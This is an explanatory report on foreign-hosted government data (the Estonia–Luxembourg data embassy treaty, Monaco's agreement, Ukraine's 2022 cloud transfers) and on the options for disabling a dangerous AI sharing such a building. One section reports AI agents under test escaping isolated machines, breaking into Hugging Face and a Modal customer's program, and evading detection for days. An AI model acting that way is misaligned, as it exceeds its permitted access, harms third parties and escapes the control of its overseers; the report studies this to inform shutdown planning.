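# Foreign governments' data in data centers abroad, and the problem of disabling a dangerous AI in the same building

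## Why do governments keep data abroad, and how could a dangerous AI come into it?

Some governments keep copies of their most important records, such as the population register or the land register, on computers in other countries. Estonia does so in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement, Monaco has a similar arrangement there, and Ukraine moved its records to foreign commercial clouds in 2022 without a comparable treaty. They do this so that a war, fire or cyberattack at home does not destroy the state's record of who its citizens are and what they own. The same buildings can also house other customers' computers, some of which run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. If one of those systems began to do serious damage, somebody would want to switch it off, and several ways of doing so would also shut down the computers holding the foreign government's records.

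### Data centers, clouds and backups

A data center is a building full of servers (computers that store data and run programs for people elsewhere), with their power supply, cooling and network cables. The company or public body that runs it is the provider. A large cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft rents out computing time from clusters of data centers, and calls each cluster a region. A customer picks a region, say Frankfurt, and usually doesn't learn which building or machine holds its data.

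Cloud customers commonly share machines. Software divides one physical server into several "virtual machines", each of which behaves like a separate computer, and the provider rents these to different customers. A ministry's database and a stranger's program can therefore run on the same server and store their files on the same disks. A government that doesn't want this can pay for its own servers or a locked room. It then shares only the building, including its power, cooling and outside cables.

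The harm from an outage depends on what the government keeps in the data center. Nobody uses a backup unless the original is lost, so citizens would not notice a week-long outage unless the original failed that same week. If a live service went down, the people using it would notice within minutes. In Postimees' *Estonia to establish digital embassies*, Jaan Priisalu, who then ran Estonia's Information System Authority, described three levels: a spare copy kept elsewhere, a system that officials can start up elsewhere, and a system that is always running elsewhere. Switching a service to a second site when the first one stops is called failover.

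Estonia began by storing ten critical datasets in Luxembourg and in 2026 added a live government cloud there, according to ITPro's *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (2026). Its agencies now have a working site abroad as well as a backup, and ministries must rebuild their systems from the backup once a year as a test. Estonia had tried running two government websites on Microsoft's cloud in 2014. *Implementation of the Virtual Data Embassy Solution*, by the Estonian Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications and Microsoft, records the project team's warning that services abroad would still fail if the digital identity system stayed at home and went down with everything else. It adds that a state must also keep control of its internet domain names.

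### Data embassy, sovereign cloud, ordinary contract

All three look like racks of servers in somebody else's building, but they differ in who has promised what to whom.

Under an ordinary contract, a government rents storage or computing from a foreign company, and the host state, meaning the country where the data center stands, has made no commitments. Daniel Nieto, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, points out in ITPro that when backups are spread over several cloud regions, each copy is still subject to the courts and warrants of the country it sits in. The company's home country may also have a claim to the data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities seek data from US technology companies even when it is stored overseas, according to Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law*.

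A sovereign cloud is a cloud service with added legal and technical safeguards against foreign access. France's SecNumCloud certificate is one attempt to define such safeguards. According to Digi24's *Marco Rubio le cere diplomaților săi să apere legea*, a French official said the certificate is meant to ensure that nobody can seize European data in the cloud outside the European legal framework. Products sold as sovereign clouds differ greatly, and large American providers sell them too. Nighat (2026), in *Data embassies*, considers it a sleight of hand to buy one from these providers and call it independence. A sovereign cloud normally comes without a promise from a foreign host state, often because the servers never leave the customer's own country.

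A data embassy is state data kept abroad under an agreement or a law in which the host state gives the data special legal protection. Luxembourg promised Estonia inviolability, which means that it must keep its own officials out of the site and protect it from others. Bahrain instead passed a decree in 2018 that lets foreign law replace its own for content in designated data centers. Yeong, in *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors*, doubts that this works, because the foreign state may not know that its law has been chosen and may be unable to enforce it in Bahrain. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses "digital embassy" more broadly, for arrangements that can include live services and AI computing as well as stored records.

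No ambassador works in any of these places. Talmazan, in *Why this tiny Baltic nation is building a digital embassy*, calls the Estonian site nothing more than a room full of servers. Jovan Kurbalija, who heads the diplomatic training organisation DiploFoundation, thinks "digital embassy" is a misnomer because a data vault does not represent its country, negotiate for it or deal with the society around it, as an embassy does. Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept* summarises his argument and lists the older terms he would prefer, among them "diplomatic enclave" and "diplomatic sanctuary".

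The name also leads people to make a more consequential mistake, which is to think that the site is foreign territory. Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, told Talmazan that under the agreement the site is "our territory, our jurisdiction". Yeong points out that even a real embassy is not foreign territory. It is subject to the law of the host state, which refrains from searching it and has a duty to protect it. Ukrainian officials seem to understand this. Finance.ua's *Україна планує створити за кордоном дата-центр для державних даних* reports that they are planning a data center abroad with diplomatic status, and that the deputy minister in charge has said Ukrainian law would not apply there. A data embassy is therefore best understood as a list of things that the host state has agreed not to do in a particular room. The wording of that list determines how much it restrains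 the host when the danger comes from another room.

### Why Estonia sent its registers abroad

When Estonia regained its independence in 1991, it had to work out who its citizens were and who owned the land. Taavi Kotka, the government's chief information officer during the Microsoft trial, writes in his foreword to the project's report that people proved their ancestry and property with surviving paper records. They could not do that today. The land register now exists only in digital form, and only the digital version counts as evidence, according to OECD's *Establishing the first Data Embassy in the world*.

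Kurbalija traces the policy to Estonians' fear of losing their national archives, since records had been seized in 1940 under Soviet control. Then in 2007 a wave of cyberattacks hit Estonian banks, newspapers and government sites. Estonia cut itself off from the internet for a time to cope, and people abroad could not reach its government services. It blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

The Estonian ministry and Microsoft date the start of the data embassy initiative to 2013, a year before Russia's annexation of Crimea, which is often given as its cause. Estonia had already kept backups for years on servers in its ordinary embassies, where space was short, and diplomats had carried hard drives to them. The annexation made the project more urgent. Kotka writes that the events of 2014 moved the question to the front of national debate, and Computing's *Estonian plan for 'data embassies'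 overseas to back up government databases* gives fear of Russia, heightened by Crimea, as part of the rationale.

Priisalu also argued that being able to run the state from servers abroad could help deter an invasion. An occupier wants to replace the institutions of the country it has invaded with its own. If the state carries on from abroad, the occupier has failed to do that, and invading becomes more politically damaging. The argument depends on the foreign servers staying on through the occupation, so it also depends on nobody in the host country having a pressing reason to turn them off.

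Estonia considered renting space from Microsoft instead. The 2014 trial moved the president's website and the State Gazette, where Estonia publishes its laws, to Microsoft's cloud. The trial used only public data, according to *The Electronic State Gazette was moved temporarily to the Cloud* by RIK, the state agency that runs the registers. Sikkut told Talmazan that Estonia wanted full jurisdiction over the data and that no private cloud company could give it that. Estonia ended up keeping less critical information, such as data on the road system, with Amazon and Microsoft, and the essential registers in Luxembourg, according to DW's *World's first 'data embassy'*.

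Disasters are another reason to keep data abroad. Monaco covers about three-quarters of a square mile, so a disaster that destroyed its servers would probably threaten any backup on its territory too. A fire in a South Korean government data center interrupted services and destroyed a good deal of data. The consultancy Gartner predicts that at least 15% of nations in unstable regions will have formal data embassy agreements by 2029. The Tony Blair Institute, which favours data embassies, concedes that nobody yet knows how many governments will want them.

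### The AI in the building

AI played no part in Estonia's reasons for keeping data abroad. But AI systems need the same kind of building as government data, and some governments want to run AI abroad under embassy-style protection. The Tony Blair Institute expects most states to be unable to pay for all the computing they need, and sees foreign sites as a way to get it. According to Digital Watch, a participant in a 2026 World Economic Forum panel proposed adding AI processing to offshore data vaults. If that happens, a government register and an AI system could be placed in the same building on purpose as well as by accident.

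An operator has already needed to stop an AI quickly and failed to. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into software, on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people. By the next day they had administrator-level access to several groups of its servers, and they had also taken over a program that a customer was running at the cloud provider Modal. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and it began stopping the test runs that day, but it did not make the connection to Hugging Face until 20 July, nine days after the break-in. *Brief independent investigation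 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation group METR after six days in all at OpenAI's offices, describes a coordinated hack that went on for several days. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, puts the number of agents (copies of a model, each working on a task) at about 1,200. OpenAI had missed or not acted on earlier signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI stopped its own runs and quarantined the model, and it did not need to shut a building. It was willing to act once it understood what was happening, and it controlled the machines running the tests. Another operator might lack that willingness, that control, or both, and then the provider or a government would have to stop the AI.

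### Six ways to shut it down

The ways to disable a hosted AI range from typing a few commands to bombing the data center. The table shows what each step would do in practice and who could physically take it, but not whether they would be allowed to.

| Step | Effect on the AI | Effect on others in the building | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the account | Its programs stop and its owner loses access | None | The provider; the host state by ordering the provider; a foreign state by asking, or by an order to a provider based on its territory |
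| Isolate its servers | It may keep running but can reach nothing | None if it has its own machines; customers who share them lose service or must move | The same as for suspension |
| Cut the building's network | It keeps running inside and cannot act outside | Every live service goes offline; stored data survives | The provider; the host state through telecom companies; a foreign state by sabotage or cyberattack |
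| Cut the building's power | It stops | Everything stops; data on disks normally survives | The provider; the host state, if it also stops the generators; a foreign state by attack |
| Enter and seize equipment | It stops if the team takes the right machines | Customers lose any machine or disk that leaves with the team | The host state's police or army; a foreign state with the host's consent or by a raid |
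| Destroy the site | It stops there | All data in the building is gone unless copies exist elsewhere | The armed forces of the host state or a foreign state |

Only the provider can take the first four steps without help, and it can take the first two without disturbing the whole building. It also knows which machines are whose. A host state acting without the provider has to guess which machines to target or go straight to the wider steps. Cutting the mains supply is a poor shortcut because data centers have batteries and diesel generators for power cuts.

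The order from narrow to wide is only rough. A police team that knows which rack it wants may disrupt other tenants less than a power cut would. But the legal protection of premises is meant to prevent entry, so a step with mild effects can be the most serious one legally.

The destruction of a data center is a real possibility. In March 2026, drones struck Amazon data centers in West Asia during a war. Nighat describes airports at a standstill, a closed stock market and stalled businesses. The strikes had nothing to do with a dangerous AI, but they suggest how many people outside a conflict depend on one provider's buildings.

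None of the six steps affects a copy of the AI running somewhere else. An AI company can arrange failover just as a ministry can. If it has, closing the building may take the ministry's only foreign copy of its data offline while the AI keeps running in another country.

### An invented case

Suppose a provider, P, runs a data center in host state H. One of its customers is an AI company, which runs its AI on some of P's servers. P keeps the population register of guest state G, which has 3 million people, on other servers in the same building. The AI is harming a third country, state X, by breaking into computer systems there, and the AI company has not stopped it. X wants the AI shut down. P can access the AI company's account and every switch in the building. H has police and courts, and X has none in H. G has done nothing wrong and may not know the AI is there.

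P may hold a backup of the register, or it may hold the live version that G's hospitals, banks and election officials consult every day. G may have a data embassy agreement with H, or only a contract with P.

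## What does the 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg protect?

The agreement protects one room in a Luxembourg data center, the Estonian servers in it, the data on those servers and the communications going in and out. The rest of the building stays under ordinary Luxembourg law. Jüri Ratas and Xavier Bettel, then the prime ministers of Estonia and Luxembourg, signed the ten-article agreement on 20 June 2017. In the terms of the invented case, Estonia is the guest state, the government whose data another country houses. Luxembourg is both the host state and the provider, because the state itself supplies the space. The agreement includes no commercial provider like P.

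### Why the two governments wrote a new treaty

Estonia could have relied on the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that protects embassies. Laura Kask, then chief legal officer in the office of Estonia's chief information officer, explained in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia didn't want to be the first country to ask a court whether the convention applied.

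There was good reason to doubt that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations covered Estonia's servers in Luxembourg. The convention protects the premises and archives of a diplomatic mission, but a server room without diplomats is hard to call a mission, and a country's land register is not obviously an archive of its embassy. Ian Walden, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, told Microsoft that the convention could be read as supporting data embassies. But he thought its enforceability "somewhat doubtful", because much would depend on whether the host really treated a server rack like a consular post. Estonia wanted the data to be safe during an invasion, which would be a bad time to test the question in court.

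*The Estonian Data Embassy and the Applicability of the Vienna Convention* (Robinson, Kask and Krimmer, 2019) examines whether the convention applies to the data embassy in Luxembourg, an arrangement Kask had worked on in government. *The Data Embassy under Public International Law* (Sierzputowski, 2019) compares the Luxembourg agreement with the convention. According to Basu, in *How data embassies can promote data security for all*, Sierzputowski's paper covers the rules on premises, archives and the host's duty of protection. The convention defines a mission's premises as buildings or parts of buildings used for the purposes of the mission, whoever owns them. A rented room can therefore qualify, and the data in it can count as archives that the host may not seize.

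The analogy depends on the words "for the purposes of the mission". If storing a backup of the tax register is not one of an embassy's purposes, the analogy fails. Basu himself leaves open how the convention applies to data embassies.

Official descriptions also disagree about how the agreement relates to the convention. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation carries a project description saying that the two countries agreed to "expand" the convention. Luxembourg's government told its parliament that the convention does not apply at all. In its commentary in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2023), the parliamentary file on the treaty, the government concedes that the privileges draw heavily on the convention but denies that the site is an embassy in law or in diplomacy. The preamble supports Luxembourg's position, since it places the agreement "in the spirit of"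 the convention but describes the convention as "not sufficient" as a legal framework for hosting data. Estonia therefore probably can't rely on the rules on embassies for anything the ten articles don't cover.

The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding in November 2016 and added a lease and a service-level agreement (a contract on how reliably the site must run) in October 2017. Luxembourg's advisory Council of State, the Conseil d'État (2017), had no objection to the substance of the treaty and criticized only the bill's partly English title. Luxembourg's parliament approved the treaty on 14 November by 58 votes to 2. One deputy, Fernand Kartheiser, proposed a motion asking the government to seek an update of the international conventions on diplomatic relations, because their drafters in 1961 couldn't have foreseen digital archives. Estonia's parliament also passed an act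 approving the treaty, as reported in Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the "data embassy" concept*.

Luxembourg's deputies asked about the economic benefits, and officials told them an online attack was fairly unlikely because the site would not be connected to the internet. The minutes record no question about what would happen if Luxembourg needed to switch the site off.

### The room, and who may enter it

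Article 1 defines the protected premises as "a dedicated data centre space provided by the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg", and separately defines the data center as the facility that hosts the systems. The rules on entry and protection apply only to the premises. They don't cover corridors, generator rooms or other customers' rooms, even if the Estonian servers can't run without the equipment in them.

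Under Article 2, Luxembourg must provide the room "in full working condition", let Estonia's authorised representative in, and charge the rent that the two sides' IT authorities agree on. The treaty does not define "full working condition" or set a deadline for repairs, which are terms that normally belong in a service-level agreement.

Article 3 makes the room inviolable, which exempts it from search, requisition (a government taking property for its own use), attachment (a court freezing property to secure a claim) and execution (the seizure of property to satisfy a judgment). No Luxembourg official, whether administrative, judicial, military or police, may enter without prior approval from Estonia's representative. The only exception is a fire or another emergency that requires immediate protective measures and could endanger safety, in which case Luxembourg must presume that Estonia has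 approved.

Embassies have no such exception, because Article 22 of the diplomatic convention requires the consent of the head of the mission for entry, even in a fire. Consulates do have one, in Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which Saint Lucia's Attorney General's Chambers reproduces in *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023). Luxembourg can therefore enter Estonia's room more easily than an embassy. The Luxembourg government's commentary likens the room to a diplomatic mission and then points out the exception, so the government knew it was departing from the embassy model. Luxembourg's 2021 agreement with Monaco also has an exception, worded differently.

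| Text | Who must stay out | When the host may enter without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic convention, Article 22 | Agents of the host state | Never |
| Consular convention, Article 31 | Host authorities, from the part used only for consular work | In "fire or other disaster requiring prompt protective action" |
| Estonia and Luxembourg, Article 3 | Luxembourg officials of every kind | In fire or other emergencies that require immediate protective measures and could endanger safety |
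| Monaco and Luxembourg, Articles 4 and 5 | Everybody except Monaco's representatives, agents and judicial authorities | In fire or another emergency that requires access in order to protect the room itself |

The Estonian wording is the widest of the four. "Emergencies" is broader than "disaster", and the clause doesn't specify whose safety must be at risk or where the danger must come from. A fire in the next room would surely count, but it is less clear whether a program running there and harming people in another country would. The clause mentions fire first and refers to protective measures, so its drafters were probably thinking of physical danger on the site, but they didn't write that limit down. The Monaco agreement does include such a limit, since it allows Luxembourg to enter only to protect Monaco's room.

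The exception also applies just to entry. It appears only in Article 3, and the articles on data and communications contain nothing like it, so firefighters may break into the room but gain no additional right to copy a disk.

Article 4 requires Luxembourg to take "all appropriate measures" to protect the room against any intrusion or damage on its territory. This duty covers threats from anyone, including burglars and foreign agents, whereas Article 3 restrains only Luxembourg's own officials. Luxembourg's measures are sufficient if they match the protection it gives itself, which the government's commentary equates with NATO's standards for physical security. Luxembourg therefore does not guarantee that the room will never be damaged.

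### The servers, the data and the lines

Article 5 gives the Estonian equipment immunity from courts and legal process. Somebody who won a lawsuit against Estonia could not have the servers seized to collect the money, and a prosecutor could not take them with a warrant. The immunity covers the equipment and software licenses that Estonia has put in the room, but not the building's cooling plant, generators or outside cables if they belong to somebody else.

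The agreement doesn't protect people either. An Estonian technician who isn't an accredited diplomat has no special status in Luxembourg. The police could arrest the technician in the car park, although they couldn't enter the room to do so.

Article 6 treats all the data and information systems that Estonia stores in the room as Estonian archives and makes them inviolable. This matters if the data ever leaves the protected premises, for example if workers have to carry Estonia's disks out of a burning building. Article 5 would still protect the disks as Estonian equipment, and there is a good argument that their contents would remain Estonian archives. But Article 6 refers to "the archives of the premises", so Luxembourg could claim that archives lose their protection when they leave the premises.

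Estonia may also use any code or encryption for its official communications and send them by diplomatic courier. Luxembourg must treat the room's communications as it treats those of diplomatic missions. The broadest protection is in paragraph 5, which says that no communication of the premises may be subject to censorship or to "any restriction of any kind". Read literally, this would forbid Luxembourg to cut or slow the Estonian connection for any reason. But the paragraph also mentions confidentiality and gives magnetic tapes, diskettes and films as examples, so in context it seems to prohibit only reading, filtering and confiscating communications. Which reading is correct would matter a good deal if Luxembourg ever wanted to disconnect the whole building.

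Under the last paragraph of Article 6, if force majeure interrupts communications, the room gets the same priority treatment as diplomatic missions. The treaty defines force majeure as an unforeseeable event that is beyond the parties' control, is not their fault, and prevents them from fulfilling their obligations. Apart from the definition, the term appears only in this paragraph. No general clause excuses Luxembourg from its duties in such an event, so it would have to look for an excuse in general international law.

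### Misuse, disputes and leaving

A dangerous AI would most likely be running in somebody else's room, but it could be on Estonia's own servers. Article 7 forbids Estonia to use the premises in a way incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with other rules of international law. An Estonian system that attacked another country's hospitals would presumably break that rule. The article does not give Luxembourg a right to inspect the room or to enter it after a breach. Luxembourg would have to persuade Estonia, rely on presumed approval, or start a dispute.

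If negotiation fails, disputes go to three arbitrators. Each government has two months to appoint one, and those two then choose a third who is a national of neither country. If the appointments are not complete after three months, either side may ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make them. The award is final and binding. The treaty does not provide for urgent interim orders, so a tribunal would normally rule on a shutdown long after it happened, though it might still award compensation.

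Article 8 also makes international and European Union law the governing law of the agreement, supplemented where applicable by the law of Luxembourg. No article makes Estonian law apply in the room, although Sikkut claims that the site is under Estonian jurisdiction.

Either government can end the agreement under Article 10, but only with 24 months' written notice, so Luxembourg could not use it to remove the Estonian servers quickly if it became worried about a neighbouring tenant. After termination, Luxembourg may hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If nobody can identify that person, Luxembourg must protect the material as it would its own archives and wait for a legal representative of Estonia. The handover rules seem to have been written for an occupation of Estonia, in which two rival governments might each claim the archives.

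### How Estonia uses the room

The site has been running since 2018. According to a fact sheet by e-Estonia, the state's showcase for its digital services, the ten datasets chosen for it are the court system's electronic files, the treasury's information system, the land register, the cadastre (the record of land parcels), the business register, the population register, the register of taxable persons, the register of identity documents, the pension insurance register and the State Gazette. Some datasets might have a real-time copy and others only a periodic backup, according to the same fact sheet. After a disaster at home, Estonia could therefore have a current population register but a land register that was days or weeks old.

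Each ministry prepares a backup that others could use to rebuild its system if its own staff were unavailable. The backup is encrypted and sent to Luxembourg over a private encrypted connection. Allan Allmere, an infrastructure adviser at Estonia's justice and digital ministry, told ITPro that officials can download the data at any time but that nothing on the site can be altered or deleted. An intruder who wiped a ministry's systems in Tallinn could not use the same access to wipe the copies. This rule does not protect the copies if the machines holding them burn or lose power.

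Encryption protects Estonia's data if the host breaks the agreement. Nieto, the Gartner analyst, says that data embassies generally work by giving the host the hardware while the keys never leave the home state. But keys kept only in Tallinn could be lost if the city were invaded. To rebuild from abroad, a guest state has to get its keys out as well as its data.

Luxembourg appealed partly because the room is in a Tier IV data center, the highest class. A Tier IV center has a spare for every component, so one failure should not interrupt service. Basu puts the expected downtime at about 26 minutes a year. The spares do not protect against a deliberate shutdown by the people who control the power supply and all its backups.

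Luxembourg's parliament approved a storage site with no internet link in 2017, but in 2026 Estonia added a live government cloud, which is useful only while people can reach it. The treaty seems broad enough to cover this, because it refers throughout to "data and information systems" and Article 1 allows telecommunications equipment. Its protection suits a backup better, though. Treating a running service as an archive makes it unlawful to search or seize it, but doesn't clearly oblige Luxembourg to keep it running, which is the protection citizens would notice. The closest thing to such a duty is the promise in Article 2 to provide the room in full working condition.

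Estonia's planned third step is an archive for recovery decades from now, when today's technology may be obsolete. Estonia also announced in 2021 that it intended to open a second data embassy elsewhere, according to *Estonia's Data Embassy Initiative* (Kolessova, 2023), a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology. When Kolessova wrote, the one in Luxembourg was still the only one. She also found that the practical side of the project was largely unexplored or undisclosed to the public, so it is hard for an outsider to judge how quickly Estonia could move its services out of Luxembourg.

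### Monaco's version

On 15 July 2021 Luxembourg signed a second agreement of this kind, with Monaco, which had been looking for a site at least 150 kilometres from its territory. Monaco's government announced the creation of an "e-Embassy" in *The Principality and the Grand Duchy Linked by a New Bilateral Agreement* (2021). Like Estonia's site, it is not legally an embassy. In *Projet de loi 7957*, the bill he introduced as Luxembourg's foreign minister, Asselborn (2023) repeated that the diplomatic convention does not apply. Parliament approved the agreement in November 2022, again by 58 votes to 2. Luxembourg's Council of State found it similar to the Estonian agreement but much more detailed on some points (*Avis du Conseil d'Etat*, 2022).

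Several of the additions strengthen Monaco's protection. Officials of Luxembourg or any other country may not enter the room without Monaco's consent. Luxembourg's officials also may not seize the data remotely, which the Estonian text addresses only through the general word "inviolable". Luxembourg may not intercept Monaco's communications for administrative or judicial purposes, or restrict them in any other way. This makes it harder to argue that the ban on restrictions is only about eavesdropping, though the mention of restrictions still appears beside censorship. Luxembourg must also inform Monaco immediately after an emergency entry, while the Estonian agreement doesn't specify what happens afterward.

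Monaco also has a faster way to raise a problem. A joint commission of the two governments meets once a year, or whenever either side asks, and tries to settle disputes before they go to arbitration. The commission gives the officials involved a reason to know one another, though it is not an emergency hotline.

Monaco's room is in a data center at Bissen that belongs to Luxconnect, a company majority-owned by the Luxembourg state. Under Monaco's agreement, Luxembourg must give six months' notice before it sells the premises or hands their management to somebody else, except in cases of compelling urgency. The Estonian treaty has no such clause. Even a guest state on good terms with the host government could find a new company running the data center.

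Thierry Ewert, a lawyer at Luxembourg's foreign ministry, presented the agreement to deputies in September 2022, during an energy crisis. When Kartheiser asked about the risk of power cuts, Ewert cited the data center's Tier IV rating. Laurent Mosar asked what would happen if a third country requested access to the data, and Ewert replied that Luxembourg could never approve such a request. When another deputy asked what the hosting cost, Ewert couldn't answer because he did not know the leases, which may also contain the practical terms for an outage.

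### What the text leaves out

The Estonian agreement does not cover other tenants. No clause gives Estonia a say in who rents the neighbouring room, obliges Luxembourg to tell Estonia who the other tenants are, or requires separate power and network lines so that an operator could switch off one customer without the other. This omission was reasonable in 2017, because the state owned the building and officials told deputies that private companies could not obtain the same privileges. A commercial AI company would be a surprising neighbour there, though the treaty does not rule one out. The omission would matter more if another government copied the text for a commercial data center, where a provider may rent the next room to anybody who pays.

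The agreement also does not bind other countries, so Estonia cannot use it against a foreign government that attacks the building or sends agents into it. Estonia can only hold Luxembourg to its duty to protect the room. Ewert's answer to Mosar was about access to data, but a foreign government that feared an AI elsewhere in the building might have no interest in Monaco's data or Estonia's. It would be asking Luxembourg to turn something off, and neither agreement covers such a request.

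The treaty's most important omission is a procedure for shutting the site down. Luxembourg doesn't have to warn Estonia before cutting the power, let it take a last copy, or try narrower steps first. Article 10 requires Estonia to tell Luxembourg who its authorised representative is, but that person doesn't have to be reachable at all hours, even though the whole scheme of Article 3 depends on their approval. The closest provisions are the 24 months' notice, which is useless in an emergency, and the priority treatment for communications after force majeure. The service-level agreement may cover some of this, but it is a contract about running a server room and is unlikely to include much about a threat from a neighbouring tenant.

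The two governments could add a procedure without negotiating a new agreement. Article 9 allows them to amend the agreement in writing, and an amendment takes effect thirty days after the second government gives notice that it has completed its constitutional steps.

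## How did Ukraine move its state records to foreign clouds in 2022?

Ukraine began copying its records to Amazon and other foreign cloud companies within days of the Russian invasion of 24 February 2022, before parliament had given permission. Parliament voted on 15 March to let state registers leave the country, and that law took effect only in July. Contracts, encryption and copies in several places protect the data abroad. In the terms of the invented case, Ukraine is a guest state G that has an agreement with the provider P, but its published rules mention no agreement with the host state H.

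### The rule against storing data abroad

Amazon (2022) says Ukrainian law used to require certain government data, and some private data, to stay on servers in Ukraine. The strictest part of that rule was only ten weeks old when the invasion began, and parliament seems to have made it partly by accident. In November 2021, parliament passed a law on public electronic registers. Between the bill's first and second readings, a sentence was added that amended a different law, on personal data. In the translation by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2021), the sentence prohibited processing legally protected personal data with "cloud computing technology and data centers located outside" Ukraine's borders.

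Read literally, the ban would have stopped a Kyiv software company from keeping its customers' names on a server in Frankfurt. Baker McKenzie thought lawmakers had probably meant only the personal data in state registers. The ban took effect on 15 December, and the next day parliament passed another law to remove it. But the speaker of parliament didn't sign that law, for political reasons, and the ban was still in force in mid-January.

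A second fix was already in progress, in a cloud services bill from December 2019. Parliament passed it on 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion. The digital ministry promoted it as a way to reduce corruption and speed up innovation in government, rather than as an evacuation measure, according to Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky signs law on cloud services*. The Ombudsman of Ukraine (2022) complained on the day of the vote that the bill did not specify how to keep personal data safe in a cloud.

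### Storage devices through Kraków

On the day of the invasion, staff from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), met Ukrainian officials to discuss bringing in Snowballs, rugged boxes that each contain storage and a small computer. A ministry copies its data onto the box on site, and the data then goes to one of Amazon's data centers. This avoids a long upload. Sending 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) over a dedicated line of 10 gigabits per second would take about three months without interruption.

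According to Amazon, the first Snowballs reached Kraków, Poland, on Saturday morning and arrived at their destinations in Ukraine late that night and early on Sunday. Amazon's engineers then worked with Ukrainian technicians to load the data and move it to the cloud.

Ukraine moved some records for daily use and others for emergencies. The education ministry's records of degrees and curricula let displaced students prove their qualifications to employers and universities abroad. Amazon also helped the land cadastre build a system for citizens to look up a property's area and location. Diia, the government's app for digital identity documents and public services, runs elsewhere but copies its data and software to AWS every day, the digital ministry told dev.ua for *Foreign providers have provided state registries with access to the cloud*. It could switch to the copy if military strikes or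 power cuts disabled its usual data centers. According to dev.ua's English version, Diia "can fully operate on AWS for 2 days", which probably means that it could be running there within two days.

PrivatBank, a bank that serves 40% of Ukrainians, moved all 270 of its applications and its 4 petabytes of client data from 3,500 servers in Ukraine to the cloud in less than 45 days.

### Which law allowed the transfers?

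Amazon says a law that Ukraine's parliament passed a week before the invasion allowed government and private data to move to the cloud. In dev.ua's 2025 article *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, credits the same law with allowing registers to go abroad.

The text of the law contradicts them. Article 11 of the Law on Cloud Services prohibits government bodies from using data centers abroad to process state secrets, official information or registers established by law. The consolidated text of November 2023 marks no amendments, so this ban was probably in the version that parliament approved in February 2022. The law did help with other data, because it deleted the sentence that had banned the processing of personal data abroad, but it took effect only in September 2022, six months after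 its publication on 16 March.

Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, passed a different law for registers. On 15 March 2022, 345 members voted for bill 7152, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Rada supports creation of backup copies of public information resources*. Parliament's notice, *Ukraine enhances its cybersecurity under the martial law*, states that government bodies "will be able to use cloud servers abroad", which suggests they could not do so before. The resulting law permits registers and their backups to be kept outside Ukraine during martial law and for six months afterward. It appeared in the official gazette on 30 June and took effect the next day.

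That leaves about four months. On 12 March the cabinet had adopted Resolution 263, which dealt with similar matters. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025) write in *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* that it allowed government data to be stored abroad. They call it an amendment to Ukraine's data protection laws, but a cabinet resolution ranks below a statute and cannot amend one.

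| Date | Measure | Effect on data abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2021 | Sentence added to the personal data law takes effect | Bans processing protected personal data abroad |
| 17 February 2022 | Parliament passes the Law on Cloud Services, in force from September | Removes that ban, but bans keeping state registers abroad |
| 12 March 2022 | Cabinet adopts Resolution 263 | Allows government data abroad under martial law |
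| 15 March 2022 | Parliament passes bill 7152, in force from July | Allows registers and backups abroad until six months after martial law |
| 30 December 2022 | Cabinet adopts Resolution 1500 | Sets conditions for keeping data abroad |

The first transfers therefore probably had a weak legal basis, at least if they included personal data. How weak depends on when the data crossed the border, because copying a register onto a Snowball in Kyiv is not processing abroad. Amazon gives no date for the first upload to a foreign data center. Nobody seems to have objected, which is unsurprising given that Russian troops were outside the capital. But the transfers show that a government in an emergency may act first and settle the legal basis afterward, and a host state that fears an AI might do the same.

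### How much moved, and who hosts it

By mid-2022 Amazon was reporting more than 10 petabytes of data from 27 ministries, 18 universities, a large online school and dozens of companies, with 61 government migrations under way, according to Ukrinform's *Amazon helps Ukraine move 10 petabytes of data to cloud*. When Amazon updated its page in April 2023, it raised the counts to 42 government authorities, 24 universities and 100 government migrations, but left the 10-petabyte figure unchanged.

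The 10 petabytes are a poor measure of how much government data is abroad, because they include data from the universities and companies. If PrivatBank's 4 petabytes are part of the total, that bank alone accounts for up to two-fifths of it. Ukraine's digital ministry also gave dev.ua the 10-petabyte figure, but as the amount of storage that foreign providers had offered for backups of the registers. The amount of data moved is unlikely to equal the amount of storage offered.

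The count of registers is more useful. Interfax-Ukraine's *Amazon provides Ukraine with $75 mln of service support*, which covers an agreement on Amazon's support for 2023, reports Fedorov's statement that Amazon had helped move about 100 public registers and critical databases. In February 2025 he said that more than 100 registers and other information systems were in the cloud. All these totals come from Amazon, which was advertising its services, or from the ministry that ran the program. They are hard to reconcile with an official forecast, reported by dev.ua, that only 25 central government bodies would use cloud or data center services in 2025, rising to 47 in 2028. The forecast may leave out local authorities and state enterprises, which could explain part of the difference from Amazon's 42.

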